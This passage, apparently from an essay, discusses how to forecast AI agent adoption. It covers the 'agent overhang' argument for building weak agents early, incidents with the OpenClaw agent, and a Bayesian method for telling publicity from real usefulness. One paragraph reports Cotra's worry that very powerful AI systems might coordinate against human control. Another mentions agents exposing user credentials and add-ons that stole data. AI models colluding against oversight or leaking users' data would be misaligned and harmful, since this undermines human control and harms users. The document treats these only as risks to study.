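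Cotra also asked Narayanan what he would think if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he wanted to use it. He said this would be a big shift and would significantly change his evaluation. Muse and Dots launched in that period, which counts against Cotra's worry that companies wouldn't bother. It is less clear whether they work well enough, and two months after their launch Narayanan and his co-authors still expected institutions to set the pace.

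The evidence so far fits the idea that individuals and organisations respond differently to visible progress. Individuals installed OpenClaw within days of hearing about it, despite its problems. Chinese state agencies and banks had also heard about it, but their government restricted its use. Visibility therefore seems most useful for forecasting everyday products, while institutional change seems most useful for forecasting unsupervised use at work and paid replacement.

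### The case for building weak agents early

If people respond only to what they can see, they may also ignore the dangers of agents until they see some of them. For this reason, Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that AutoGPT was good news, even though he considered powerful agents a threat to humanity.

He would have preferred that nobody turn language models into agents. But AutoGPT showed that people would do it as soon as they could, so the only choice left was when. If people waited, models would keep improving while nobody saw what they could do as agents. He called this unused ability an "agent overhang". Someone would eventually add a scaffold, and people would face a very capable agent without having dealt with weaker ones. Building agents from weak models would cause smaller accidents first, which would give people a chance to correct mistakes.

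By METR's figures, agents' time horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months, which gave people time to get used to them. If there had been an overhang, the first agent people saw would have had a 27-hour horizon.

Narayanan made a similar point about dangerous uses of AI, saying that weak models let society build up an "immune system". OpenClaw is some evidence for both points. Badly configured agents exposed users' credentials, and people published add-ons that stole data. Mowshowitz had predicted problems like these for anyone who let an agent read their email. The problems came to light while agents were still fairly limited, and developers quickly fixed some of them.

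The argument has two serious difficulties. The visibility argument implies that early agents attract developers and money, so building them may bring the dangerous ones closer. Lessons from weak agents may also fail to carry over to powerful ones. Cotra worried that very powerful AI systems might coordinate against human control, in which case people couldn't rely on some AIs to keep others in check.

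Accidents also serve as warnings only if people treat them that way, which is why Mowshowitz wanted people to name their triggers in advance. He expected companies to change their triggers once they were met.

### How to tell publicity from a signal

Choosing tasks in advance is also the best protection against being misled by publicity. A company can pick its most impressive demonstration after seeing all its results, and the public can do the same when choosing which videos to share. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, used one such demonstration to argue for independent evaluation. A forecaster can write down ten ordinary errands before a product launches, then look for tests of those errands and ignore the rest.

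Results from unpaid users are the quickest evidence to check. Mowshowitz took only a couple of weeks to notice that AutoGPT's users had few results to show. The useful reports describe a finished task and how much help the agent needed, and they come from people with no product to sell. Repeat use takes longer to measure but is harder to fake, because people who are only curious about an agent eventually stop using it.

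| Check | AutoGPT in April 2023 | OpenClaw in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid users' results | Few, and mostly things a chatbot could do | Many, with more satisfaction about the work than about cost or risk |
| Tasks named in advance | No results | 42% completed, in a rival's test |
| Repeat use | No figures | No figures, though discussion continued for months |

The value of each check depends on how much more often useful agents pass it than useless ones do. To take invented percentages, suppose a forecaster gives a new agent a 20% chance of being useful, and thinks that 30% of useful agents and 15% of useless ones become famous at launch. If the agent becomes famous, its odds of being useful double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to 33%. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that 40% of useful agents keep half their new users for three months, but only 5% of useless ones do. If the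 agent passes this check too, its odds increase eightfold, and the probability rises from 33% to 80%. A forecaster who thinks that useless agents become famous just as often as useful ones should not change the forecast when a new agent reaches the top of GitHub.
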